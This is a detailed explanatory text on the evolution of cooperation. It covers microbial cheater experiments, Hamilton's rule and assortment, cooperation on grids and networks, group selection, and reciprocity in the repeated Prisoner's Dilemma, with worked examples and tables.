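Group output and stability are also separate questions, because selection within a population favours whichever type grows faster, whatever the effect on the total. From competitions at several starting shares, MacLean and colleagues estimated that cooperators would settle at 38 per cent with the types mixed on the plate and at 46 per cent with them in separate patches. In the model, neither equilibrium is the mixture that grows best. In *Cheating yeast help group*, the biologist Michael Travisano suggested to Arnold that yeast populations may tolerate cheats because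 a mixture benefits everyone. Gore warned in the same article that one must still ask what the mixture will evolve into.

### A projected equilibrium

In another yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, cooperation means forming "snowflake" clusters. In *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026) let each culture stand for seven minutes a day and transferred only cells from the bottom. The clusters grow more slowly than single cells but sink four to five times faster. Cheats remain single, but they can stick to a cluster and sink with it.

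The researchers diluted some cultures before letting them settle, so that cheats met fewer clusters. They tested four densities over 15 transfers, or about 60 generations. Cheats declined relative to cooperators at every density, and fastest in the most dilute cultures. In separate measurements, dilution made cheats worse at reaching the bottom, while the clusters sank about equally well at every density. This is good evidence that crowding helps these cheats.

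The evidence for stable coexistence is much weaker. Zorrilla González and Travisano fitted curves to the declining ratio of cheats to cooperators and used the level where each curve flattened out as a projected equilibrium. They describe these projections as rough summaries of short-term trends. A slow decline to extinction could look much the same over 15 transfers. MacLean and colleagues also fitted curves, but they had seen one type increase from starting shares below their estimates and the other increase from starting shares above them. The *K. lactis* work still lacks a test of whether a few cheats added to a population of clusters would increase.

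Crowding helps cheats in baker's yeast too. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma and polymorphism in yeast SUC genes* (2004), Greig and Travisano grew invertase producers and cheats together on plates. According to Koschwanez and colleagues, the producers' share grew at low density, because the cheats were too far away to use the producers' sugar, and shrank at high density.

### How the culture method changes the result

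Most of these experiments used batch cultures, in which cells grow until they run out of food and the experimenter then moves some to fresh medium. The alternative is a chemostat, a vessel with a constant inflow of medium and outflow of cells. *Nutrient limitation determines the fitness of cheaters in bacterial siderophore cooperation* (Sexton and Schuster, 2017) compared the two methods using *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and its iron-gathering siderophores.

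Siderophores consist mainly of carbon and nitrogen, so Sexton and Schuster reasoned that making them should slow growth only when one of those elements is scarce. In batch cultures, cheats had no significant advantage whether carbon or phosphorus limited growth. In chemostats, they had a large advantage when carbon was scarce and none when phosphorus was scarce. Cooperators in the carbon-limited chemostats grew about 14 per cent more slowly than cheats, close to the 12 per cent that a model of the cell's metabolism predicted.

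Cheats in the carbon-limited chemostats rose to about 95 per cent of the population and then levelled off, perhaps at a coexistence equilibrium. One explanation Sexton and Schuster suggest is that cooperators keep a little of their siderophore, as yeast keeps a little of its sugar. Cooperators could then do better than cheats when siderophores are scarce, and would recover if their share fell below 5 per cent.

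Alternatively, as cheats spread and the siderophore becomes scarce, iron might replace carbon as the limiting nutrient. Making siderophores would then no longer slow a cell's growth. Cheats would stop spreading, but this alone would not give cooperators an advantage, so they could still disappear by chance. Starting cooperators at 1 per cent of the population and measuring whether their share increased would help to decide between the explanations.

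### Does the same thing happen in nature?

Engineered strains can differ in a single gene, so if cooperators increase when rare, the experimenter can be fairly sure that the gene is responsible. But deleting a gene shows only how a cheat would fare if it existed, not whether such cheats arise and survive outside the laboratory.

Evidence from nature gives little support to the idea that some yeast cheat by not making invertase. An earlier survey found that 11 of 91 baker's yeast strains lacked invertase, and biologists often cited this variation as a sign of natural cheating. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, pointed out that most of those strains came from places associated with people, such as wineries and olive processing sites. They instead tested 110 wild strains. Eighty were *Saccharomyces paradoxus*, a wild relative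 of baker's yeast that lives on oak and maple trees, and the other 30 were baker's yeast from apparently natural sources.

All 110 strains made invertase, and all made more than the standard laboratory cooperator. Bozdag and Greig think that differences in invertase genes probably reflect how much sucrose is available in each habitat. Strains from olives, which contain little sucrose, may have lost the enzyme because they did not need it. Bozdag and Greig's sample varied too little to prove this, and cheats may exist in other habitats. Still, the strains found on oak trees clearly do not match the laboratory equilibrium of 30 per cent cooperators.

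Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, object more generally that in the replicator equation all differences in fitness come from the game, while real strains may also grow at different rates when alone. In sucrose, for example, a lone invertase producer grows faster than a lone cheat.

In their numerical example, cheats grow at a rate of 1 when very sparse, and each unit of cheats lowers this rate by 4, so a population of cheats stops growing at a density of 0.25. Each unit of cheats lowers the cooperators' growth rate by 5, so rare cooperators in this population grow at r − 1.25, where r is their own rate when sparse. They can invade if r is greater than 1.25, even though the effects of the two types on each other rank as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cheats can also invade cooperators in this example, so the two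 types coexist.

This is a good reason not to predict an outcome from a payoff table that leaves out part of the organisms' growth. The invasion test avoids this problem because it measures growth from all sources together. Gore's formula also avoids it, because it counts the sugar that a lone producer keeps as part of the producer's payoff.

The evidence that cheating occurs in nature is stronger for siderophores. *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron* (Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2017) reports on 315 strains of *Pseudomonas* collected from eight soil and eight pond communities. About 9 per cent of the strains made little or no pyoverdine, the main siderophore, and these were found in 14 of the 16 communities.

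The researchers chose eight of these non-producing strains and made each compete with two pyoverdine producers from its own community, one whose pyoverdine it could use and one whose pyoverdine it could not. Non-producers beat producers in four of the eight pairs in which they could use the pyoverdine. They lost heavily to producers whose pyoverdine they could not use, because it bound iron in a form they could not take up.

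Some of these natural strains therefore cheat successfully, but only against certain neighbours. The strains also differ in many genes besides those for pyoverdine, so one may win or lose for reasons unrelated to iron. A community with several incompatible forms of pyoverdine differs from a flask containing one cooperator and one cheat, because a cheat that exploits one producer may be unable to use another producer's pyoverdine.

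## How does meeting one's own kind change the outcome?

Defection stops being an evolutionarily stable strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma if cooperators meet one another often enough. The earlier proof of its stability depends on individuals meeting at random, in which case a few cooperators in a large population of defectors would almost never meet each other. In nature, cooperators often do meet each other, because many organisms live near their relatives.

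Biologists call this tendency assortment. In the simplest model, an individual meets a partner of its own type with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. The chance of meeting a cooperator is then

r + (1 − r)x for a cooperator, and

(1 − r)x for a defector.

The difference between these chances is r, however common cooperators are. If a cooperator gives up c to provide its partner with b, the average payoffs are

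W(C) = b[r + (1 − r)x] − c

W(D) = b(1 − r)x,

and subtracting the second from the first gives

W(C) − W(D) = rb − c.

Cooperators therefore do better if rb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed 1/3.

| Assortment r | Share of cooperators | Cooperators' payoff | Defectors' payoff | Cooperators' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | −0.16 | 0.24 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 1.76 | 2.16 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
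| 0.5 | 90% | 1.85 | 1.35 | 0.5 |

The cooperators' lead does not depend on x, so negative frequency dependence plays no part in this result and the two types never settle into a stable mixture. Above the threshold, cooperators take over from any starting mix because they receive more of the benefit that cooperators produce. Cooperation is then an ESS and defection is not. Below the threshold, defectors take over from any starting mix.

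### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton published the condition rb > c in 1964 as a rule about help between relatives, where r is their genetic relatedness. For full siblings, r is 1/2. If an animal has a rare gene for helping, there is an even chance that its sibling inherited the same copy from their parents. Otherwise, the sibling's gene is in effect a random draw from the population, as in the model above. With b = 3 and c = 1, a gene for helping full siblings spreads, but a gene for helping half siblings (r = 1/4) does not.

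Kinship is only one source of assortment. *The inclusive fitness controversy* mentions "greenbeard" mechanisms, in which carriers of a gene favour each other without being relatives in the ordinary sense. In *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, the economist Matthijs van Veelen defines r as the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the chance that a defector meets one.

The rule takes this simple form because b and c are the same whoever the partner is. For any four payoffs, the cooperators' lead is

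r(R − P) + (1 − r)[x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)].

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the cooperators' lead becomes 2r − (1 − r)(1 + x), which depends on their share x. Rare cooperators can invade if r is above 1/3, but common cooperators resist rare defectors only if r is above 1/2. Under random meeting, the defectors' lead shrinks as they spread but never disappears. When r is between 1/3 and 1/2, it reverses once cooperators are rare enough, so the two types coexist. At r = 0.4, the population settles at one third cooperators.

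This range can be wide. For the virus phi6, Turner and Chao's estimated payoffs imply that defection would stop being stable at an r of about 0.51, but cooperation would not become stable until r reached about 0.85.

Biologists have long disagreed about how general Hamilton's rule is. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) reports a consensus that the classical version works when fitness effects are linear and independent. Other cases need extra terms, such as one for the additional effect of two cooperators meeting. Defining b and c statistically makes the classical rule always give the right answer, but their values may then change as the population changes. In the example above, no fixed values of b and c would predict the mixture at one third.

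### Cooperators on a grid

Assortment can arise without any ability to recognise cooperators, because organisms that do not move far tend to have relatives as neighbours. Complexity Explorables' *Prisoner's Kaleidoscope* credits Martin Nowak and Robert May with introducing the best-known model of this in 1992. Individuals occupy the squares of a grid and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Each square is then taken over by the type that scored highest among its occupant and the neighbours. This can represent either the winner's offspring moving in or the occupant copying the winner.

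Suppose each individual has eight neighbours, with b = 3 and c = 1 in each meeting. A lone cooperator among defectors scores −8 and disappears at once, but a three-by-three block of cooperators survives. The cooperator in the middle scores 16, and the other eight all have it as a neighbour, so they go on cooperating. The best-placed defector has three cooperating neighbours and scores 9. None of those three scores more than 7, so the defector keeps defecting and the block stays the same size.

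A lone defector among cooperators at first scores 24, and its eight neighbours become defectors. These nine defectors each have fewer cooperators to exploit, and the highest score among them is now 15. Each cooperator next to the block still has a neighbour that is surrounded only by cooperators and scores 16, so defection stops spreading.

Cooperators can spread when the benefit is larger. Along a straight border between the two types, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5b − 8c, while a defector has three and scores 3b, so the cooperators advance if b > 4c. According to EvoLudo, clusters can expand this way along straight boundaries but are vulnerable at corners and ragged edges.

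These results depend heavily on the rule for replacing individuals. In *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010) used the same kind of grid with a less decisive rule, under which an individual looks at one random neighbour and may copy it if the neighbour scored higher. Cooperators then always failed to invade if c/b was above about 0.15, so they would fail with b = 3 and c = 1. Just below that limit, they needed a cluster of about 60 to survive. Fu and colleagues also point out that Nowak and May's original payoffs were on the border between a Prisoner's Dilemma and a snowdrift game, which made cooperation easier.

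### Benefits, costs and the number of neighbours

In 2006, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found an approximate condition for many kinds of network. Selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k,

where k is the average number of neighbours. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation succeeds on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a square grid with four.

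In one model, each individual has k neighbours, and a cooperator loses c to give each of them b. When a random individual dies, its neighbours compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness. Suppose one competitor is a cooperator and another is a defector. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them than the defector has, so it receives b more. But it also loses c for each of its k neighbours, including the one that died, so it does better if b > kc. This resembles Hamilton's rule with 1/k in place of relatedness, r.

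The derivation assumes that:

- the network does not change;
- the population is much larger than k;
- selection is weak, meaning that the game has only a small effect on fitness.

"Favours" also has a technical meaning here: one cooperator's descendants are more likely to take over the population than a neutral mutant's, whose chance is 1 in N in a population of N. In a population of 500 that chance is 0.2 per cent, so even a favoured cooperator usually leaves no lasting lineage. Whether rare cooperators tend to increase is a separate question. Ohtsuki and colleagues cite an earlier model, with empty places, in which they do so only if b/c > k²/(k − 1), or about 5.3 with four neighbours.

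The order of birth and death matters too. Suppose an individual first reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. The competitors at the edge of a cluster are now a neighbouring cooperator and defector. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has this cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same benefits, and only the cooperator gives up fitness to help, so selection never favours cooperation. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) shows that this remains true for any starting arrangement of the two types.

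Biologists had already found a similar problem in 1992. Limited movement puts cooperators next to relatives, but also makes them compete with the relatives they help. Doebeli and Hauert report that in some early models the two effects cancelled exactly, so living in clusters made no difference. They consider these results too pessimistic, because competition between relatives matters much less if the model has empty places or if individuals compete over a wider area than they cooperate.

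Later work has extended the rule to less uniform conditions. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, replace k with an "effective degree" for networks in which some connections are stronger than others. Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, let the game between neighbours change over time, as it might with the seasons. They scale every game so that R = 1 and P = 0. Cooperators are then more likely than defectors to take over if the average of

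(T − R) + (P − S)

over the games is less than 2/(k − 1). For a single simple Prisoner's Dilemma, this reduces to b/c > k.

With several games, averaging b/c can give the wrong answer, because periods of low return count for more than the average suggests. Suppose everyone has four neighbours, and b/c is 3 half of the time and 6 the other half. The average ratio of 4.5 seems high enough to favour cooperators, but the sum in Pi and colleagues' condition is 1 in the first game and 0.4 in the second. Its average is 0.7, just over the limit of 2/3, so defectors have the better chance.

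### Why a grid can reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game

Assortment also helps cooperators in the snowdrift game. With b = 3 and c = 2, half of a well-mixed population cooperates at equilibrium. The formula for any four payoffs gives 75 per cent when r is 0.2, and cooperators take over completely once r reaches 1/3. One might therefore expect cooperators to do better on a grid.

In 2004, Hauert and Doebeli found that cooperators in the snowdrift game often do worse on a grid, where individuals interact only with their neighbors, than in a well-mixed population. In a later review, they explained that the grid increased cooperation when the cost of cooperating was low but reduced it at moderate costs. At high costs, cooperators disappeared from the grid even though they would have persisted in a well-mixed population.

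The growth of a small cluster shows why. With b = 3 and c = 2.5, 29 per cent of a well-mixed population would cooperate. A cooperator scores 1.75 against another cooperator and 0.5 against a defector, while a defector scores 3 against a cooperator and 0 against another defector. Each individual has eight neighbours and sometimes copies one that scored higher.

A lone cooperator among defectors scores 4, and each of its neighbours scores 3, so a neighbour may start to cooperate. Two cooperators side by side score 5.25 each. A defector at either end of the pair touches only one cooperator and scores 3, so it may switch to cooperating. A defector along the side touches both and scores 6, so a cooperator may copy it and defect. The cluster therefore tends to grow at its ends and shrink from its sides.

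If a cluster of cooperators grows into a row of three, the cooperator in the middle scores 6.5, but the defectors on either side of it touch all three cooperators and score 9, so the row may break in the middle. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, such thin clusters cannot survive, and only compact groups of cooperators do, because a cooperator loses c in every meeting with a defector.

Fu and colleagues saw this difference in their simulations. When conditions were difficult, cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma formed compact clusters, while those in the snowdrift game formed thin, branching ones. Near the limit of survival, most snowdrift clusters had just one or two members. Cooperators reach that limit when a lone cooperator's score only matches that of the defectors around it, which happens when 8(b − c) = b. With b = 3, cooperators disappear if c is above about 2.6, even though 22 per cent of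 a well-mixed population would cooperate at that value.

Fu and colleagues call the snowdrift pattern negative assortment because cooperators have more defectors than cooperators as neighbours. But this would also be true if individuals met at random and cooperators were in the minority, so it does not show that r is below zero. The worked example shows that defectors beside several cooperators score highest and are the ones others copy.

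Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory: Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics*, dispute how much the difference between the games explains, noting that Nowak and May used a different updating rule from Hauert and Doebeli. When they applied the same rule to both games, a grid helped cooperators in both if the temptation T was low and harmed them if it was high.

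Fu and colleagues' later results are compatible with this. They used the same rule for both games, but the games also differed in temptation (T). With payoffs scaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, cooperators died out at a T of about 1.15 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and about 1.78 in the snowdrift game. The branching clusters in the snowdrift game therefore appeared at much higher temptations than the compact clusters in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

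The updating rule can reverse a network's effect on cooperation. EvoLudo's *Social Dilemmas* reports that the harm to cooperation is greatest when individuals copy more successful neighbours, and almost disappears when neighbours compete to replace an individual that has died. For the second rule, Pi and colleagues give an equation for the change in cooperators' share under weak selection. By this equation, with four neighbours, b = 3 and c = 2, the equilibrium is 90 per cent cooperators, compared with 50 per cent in a well-mixed population. Morita's *Evolutionary game on networks with high clustering coefficient* (2015) compares four updating rules for the snowdrift game and concludes that general statements that lattices enhance cooperation "are misleading".

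### Selection among groups

Cooperators can also benefit from assortment if the population consists of separate groups. Defectors have more offspring than cooperators within every mixed group, but groups with more cooperators grow faster.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each. Cooperators make up 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second. Members meet at random within their own group, with b = 3 and c = 1. Everyone has two offspring plus the payoff from the game. In the first group, defectors average 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4 offspring and cooperators average 3.4. In the second, defectors average 2.6 and cooperators 1.6.

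| | Members before | Cooperators before | Members after | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1,000 | 80% | 3,600 | 75.6% |
| Second group | 1,000 | 20% | 2,400 | 13.3% |
| Both groups | 2,000 | 50% | 6,000 | 50.7% |

In another case of Simpson's paradox, cooperators' share falls in both groups but rises in the whole population, because the group with more cooperators grows more.

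Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. A cooperator's average chance of meeting a cooperator is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a defector's is 0.32. The difference, r, is 0.36, slightly above the required 1/3. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* calculates r from the make-up of groups in a similar way, and in its simulations cooperators increase when rb > c. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) lists kin selection, networks and group selection as separate mechanisms. They bring cooperators together in different ways, but in simple cases like this one the same inequality can describe them.

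The cooperators' gain does not last if the groups remain separate. In the example, their overall share peaks at 51.6 per cent after two generations and falls below half by the fourth. By then most of the population descends from the first group, in which defectors are still gaining. For cooperators to keep increasing, something must renew the differences between groups. Members might disperse and form new groups with their relatives, or a new group's few founders might all happen to be cooperators.

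Cooperators can end up mostly among other cooperators at the edge of a growing yeast colony. *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation* (2013) describes cooperators that grew faster than defectors when each type was alone but lost to them in mixed populations, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. When mixed colonies spread across agar plates, cooperators formed expanding sectors at the frontier while defectors multiplied in the interior. Rare cooperators could invade, but only when neighbouring parts of the frontier competed with each other.

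### When cooperators need cheats to spread

Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, describe a model in which cooperators may die out without cheats. In most models of group selection, by contrast, cheats only hinder cooperators.

Cheats in this model reproduce up to four times as fast as cooperators. A group splits in two when it is full. At most one group dies in each time step, with a fixed probability, and groups with more cooperators are less likely to die. Each group's risk therefore falls as the number of groups rises, so a small population is in much more danger than a large one.

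Suppose a full group has 20 members and one group dies in half of all time steps. By the paper's approximate formula, a population of cooperators needs at least about 75 groups to be more likely to grow than to die out, while a population of the fastest cheats needs only about 19. Cooperators starting alone with 30 groups would probably disappear. With cheats present, the number of groups can rise quickly, which makes every group safer. Once the environment is full, groups no longer gain by multiplying faster, and cooperators can replace the cheats because their groups survive better.

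In simulations with these numbers and room for only 45 groups, cooperators replaced the cheats, but the whole population then died out because 45 groups of cooperators could not sustain themselves.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- The number of deaths does not increase with the number of groups.
- Cheats' reproductive advantage is the same whatever the make-up of their group.
- Cooperation makes a group safer only relative to other groups, and does not reduce the total number of deaths.

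When Babajanyan and colleagues changed the third assumption so that cooperation did reduce deaths, cooperators no longer needed cheats. These cheats are also unusual because, under the second assumption, they grow fast even without cooperators. They are closer to pioneers that prepare the way for a slower competitor than to the sugar-stealing yeast of the previous section. The model does not produce coexistence either, because eventually one type takes over or everything dies.

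The first assumption is unrealistic, as Babajanyan and colleagues acknowledge, but a simulated biofilm (a layer of bacteria attached to a surface) gave a similar result without it. Some of its cells made a sticky material that held neighbouring cells together, but these cells divided only a fifth as fast as the others. Cells died only at the exposed surface of the film, so a larger film had a smaller fraction of its cells at risk. A single founder established a lasting film in 72 of 100 trials if it did not make the material and in 19 of 100 if it did. But when one cell in an established film of non-producers began to make the material, its descendants took over in 99 of 100 trials.

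## When can reciprocators invade defectors, and when can they resist them?

Reciprocators cooperate only with partners that cooperate in return. They can resist defectors if partners are likely enough to meet again. A lone reciprocator usually can't invade a large population of defectors because it has nobody to cooperate with, but a small cluster of reciprocators can. In a small population, even a single reciprocator has a fair chance of invading.

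The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that animals might help each other because the way an animal acts now affects how its partner behaves later. The usual model of this idea is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two partners play several rounds. Let w now be the chance that each round is followed by another, so the average number of rounds is 1/(1 − w).

The partners must not know which round is the last. García and van Veelen (2018) explain in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* that rational players would defect in a known last round, because nobody could retaliate afterwards. They would then defect in the second-last round too, because cooperating in it would bring no reward in the last, and so on back to the first.

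Tit for Tat, the best-known reciprocal strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It became famous by winning two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, with 14 and 63 entries. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the first tournament and found that this success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for winning and the payoffs. A high average score against a particular set of entries also doesn't show that a strategy can invade a population or resist invasion.

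### Tit for Tat against Always Defect

Suppose Tit for Tat and Always Defect are the only strategies, with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9. Partners then play ten rounds on average. Two Tit for Tat players cooperate throughout and get 2 per round, or 20 in all. When a Tit for Tat player meets a defector, it cooperates once and then defects for the rest of the game, so it gets −1 and the defector gets 3. Two defectors get nothing.

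| | Partner plays Tit for Tat | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff to Tit for Tat** | (b − c)/(1 − w) = 20 | −c = −1 |
| **Payoff to Always Defect** | b = 3 | 0 |

Tit for Tat resists Always Defect if (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than b, which simplifies to

w > c/b.

This condition is Hamilton's rule with the chance of another round, w, in place of relatedness. In the example, w must exceed 1/3, so an average of just over 1.5 rounds is enough.

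Invading defectors is harder. A lone Tit for Tat player gets −1 while the defectors around it get about 0. If Tit for Tat players make up a share x of a well-mixed population, they average 21x − 1 and defectors average 3x. Tit for Tat therefore spreads only if x exceeds

c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)),

which is 1/18 in the example, or about 6 per cent. Below this invasion barrier, Tit for Tat dies out.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the common type has the advantage, whereas in the snowdrift game the rare type does. A population of Tit for Tat players and a population of defectors each resist a lone invader of the other type. Repeating the game can therefore protect existing cooperation, but defection remains an ESS against Tit for Tat.

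### How a small cluster crosses the barrier

Axelrod and William Hamilton suggested in 1981 that reciprocity could start in a cluster. Suppose Tit for Tat players are a tiny part of the population but meet each other with probability r, perhaps because they are relatives living close together. Each averages 20r − (1 − r), or 21r − 1. The surrounding defectors almost never meet a Tit for Tat player, so they get about 0. Tit for Tat players do better if r is greater than 1/21, and at any fixed r above that, their lead grows as they spread.

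To invade a population of defectors, Tit for Tat players need less than 5 per cent of their meetings to be with each other. Cooperators in the one-shot game with the same b and c need one third. Repetition lowers the requirement because two reciprocators who meet gain 20 each, while a reciprocator who meets a defector loses only 1.

The next table keeps b = 3 and c = 1 and changes the chance of another round.

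| Chance of another round, w | Average number of rounds | Barrier in a well-mixed population | Assortment a rare cluster needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 33% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Unlike reciprocators, defectors do worse when they cluster. A few defectors in a population of Tit for Tat players get 3 each time they meet one of those players and nothing when they meet each other. The more they cluster, the further their average payoff falls below the 20 that everyone else gets.

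### Chance in a small population

The barrier calculation assumes a population so large that luck averages out. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004). In their model, one individual at a time reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Eventually everyone has the same strategy. As in the network models, selection favours a mutant if its chance of taking over is higher than 1/N, the chance for a neutral mutant in a population of size N.

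Suppose there are ten individuals, each with a fitness of 10 plus its average payoff against the others. A lone Tit for Tat player has a fitness of 9, and the nine defectors have 10.3 each. But if the Tit for Tat player happens to reproduce and a defector dies, the two Tit for Tat players have a fitness of 11.3 each and the defectors have 10.7, so a single chance replacement is enough for selection to favor Tit for Tat.

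Applying the formula of Nowak and colleagues to the same payoffs gives these chances for different population sizes.

| Population size | Chance that one Tit for Tat player takes over | Chance for a neutral mutant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.004% | 0.05% |

Selection favours Tit for Tat only at intermediate population sizes, as Nowak and colleagues also found. A Tit for Tat player in a population of two helps its only rival, while in a population of 2,000, more than 100 Tit for Tat players must accumulate by chance before selection favours them.

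### The one-third rule

In a large population under weak selection, Tit for Tat has a better chance of taking over than a neutral mutant when the invasion barrier is below one third. With b = 3 and c = 1, this requires w to be above 0.6, or an average of more than 2.5 rounds.

The threshold is one-third because a new strategy's advantage or disadvantage matters more at low frequencies than at high ones. Every successful lineage passes through low frequencies, and most lineages die out there. Under weak selection, the advantage at frequency x has a weight proportional to 1 − x, and the average frequency under these weights is 1/3. In a game between pairs, the advantage changes linearly with frequency, so its weighted average equals the advantage at 1/3. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) therefore states the rule as a requirement that the invader be fitter than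 average when it makes up a third of the population.

Reciprocators need longer games to invade defectors in smaller populations. Nowak and colleagues calculated the minimum lengths for T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In an infinite population, Tit for Tat resists defectors if the average game lasts more than 2 rounds. For weak selection to favour a single Tit for Tat player taking over a population of defectors, the average must exceed 3 rounds in a large population, 6.75 in a population of four and 10.5 in a population of three.

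Nowak and colleagues proposed a new definition of an ESS for a population of size N. A common strategy must satisfy two conditions against each alternative:

- A single mutant has lower fitness than the common type.
- The mutant's chance of taking over is less than 1/N.

In the worked example with 100 individuals, Always Defect meets the first condition and fails the second. It is an ESS against Tit for Tat by Maynard Smith's definition but not by this one. The claim that defection is not evolutionarily stable could therefore be true even of a game in which a lone cooperator is always at a disadvantage.

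The two definitions can conflict in other ways when populations are small. Nowak and colleagues give an example of two strategies that are both ordinary ESSs. Only the first meets the new definition in populations of 12 or fewer, both meet it in populations of 13 to 52, and only the second meets it in populations of 53 or more.

The one-third rule doesn't depend much on how reproduction works. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) reports that researchers have derived it for a very wide range of models, including ones in which the whole population reproduces at once. But the rule requires weak selection. For any fixed strength of selection, the chance of crossing a barrier approaches zero as the population grows, so the rule fails in the last two rows of the table even though the barrier is only 1/18. Under strong selection, according to *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), the finite-population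 criterion becomes equivalent to the ordinary one. In games with more than two players, the lead is no longer a straight line, and the barrier's position alone doesn't determine whether selection favors invasion.

Even when selection favours Tit for Tat, most attempts to invade fail. In the population of 100, it would take about 22 lone Tit for Tat players on average, arriving one after another, for one to succeed.

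### What mistakes do to Tit for Tat

The cases so far have not included accidental defections. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by mistake, its partner retaliates in the next round, the first player then retaliates for that, and the two take turns defecting until another mistake happens. The second mistake is as likely to start mutual defection as to restore cooperation.

In a very long game, the partners therefore both cooperate a quarter of the time, both defect a quarter of the time and take turns defecting for the other half. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, give the average payoff per round as (R + S + T + P)/4. With b = 3 and c = 1, this average is 1 instead of 2, however rare mistakes are. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players who cooperated or defected at random would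 do just as well.

Mistakes matter less in shorter games, because many games end before anyone makes one. Suppose each player does the opposite of what it intends in 1 per cent of rounds. With an average of ten rounds, two Tit for Tat players get 18.3 each, instead of the 20 they would get without mistakes. With an average of 100 rounds, they get 133 instead of 200.

Mistakes do little to help defectors directly. In the ten-round example, they raise the share of the population that Tit for Tat needs in order to spread from 5.6 to 6.7 per cent, and Tit for Tat players still do far better against each other than a defector does against them. The danger comes from players that always cooperate. Without mistakes, these players do exactly as well as Tit for Tat players when no other strategies are present, so they can spread by drift. With mistakes, they do better, because they never answer a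 mistaken defection with another defection. Once they are common enough, defectors can invade by exploiting them.

Imhof and colleagues calculated the long-run result for a large population with very long games and rare mistakes and mutations. With only Tit for Tat and Always Defect available, the population spent almost all its time playing Tit for Tat. When they added Always Cooperate, it spent almost all its time defecting.

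### Generosity and win-stay, lose-shift

One remedy is Generous Tit for Tat, in which a player always cooperates after its partner cooperates and sometimes cooperates after its partner defects. Doebeli and Hauert describe simulations in which the version that retaliated two thirds of the time did best in the long run. With this version, a mistake leads to only two further defections on average.

Generous Tit for Tat, which overlooks a fraction q of defections, resists defectors only if q is below 1 − c/(wb). This limit is 63 per cent when b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9. A defector facing this strategy gets b in the first round and qb on average in each later one, so it gains more as q rises.

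Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov. A player repeats its last move if it got T or R and changes it if it got S or P. Suppose two such players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. It gets T and defects again, while its partner gets S and switches to defecting. Both now get P, so both switch back to cooperating. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* that the rule did unexpectedly well in simulations of evolution.

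A win-stay, lose-shift player also exploits partners that always cooperate. After defecting on one by accident, it gets T and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore do badly and cannot make it easier for defectors to invade. The strategy's weakness is that it cooperates with a persistent defector every second round.

The next table compares the three reciprocal strategies in the ten-round example. The barriers and the payoffs involving Always Defect assume no mistakes.

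| | Payoff against its own kind, with 1% mistakes | Payoff against Always Defect | Always Defect's payoff against it | Barrier to invading defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 18.3 | −1 | 3 | 6% |
| **Generous Tit for Tat (retaliates two thirds of the time)** | 19.5 | −4 | 12 | 33% |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 19.5 | −5.3 | 15.8 | 56% |

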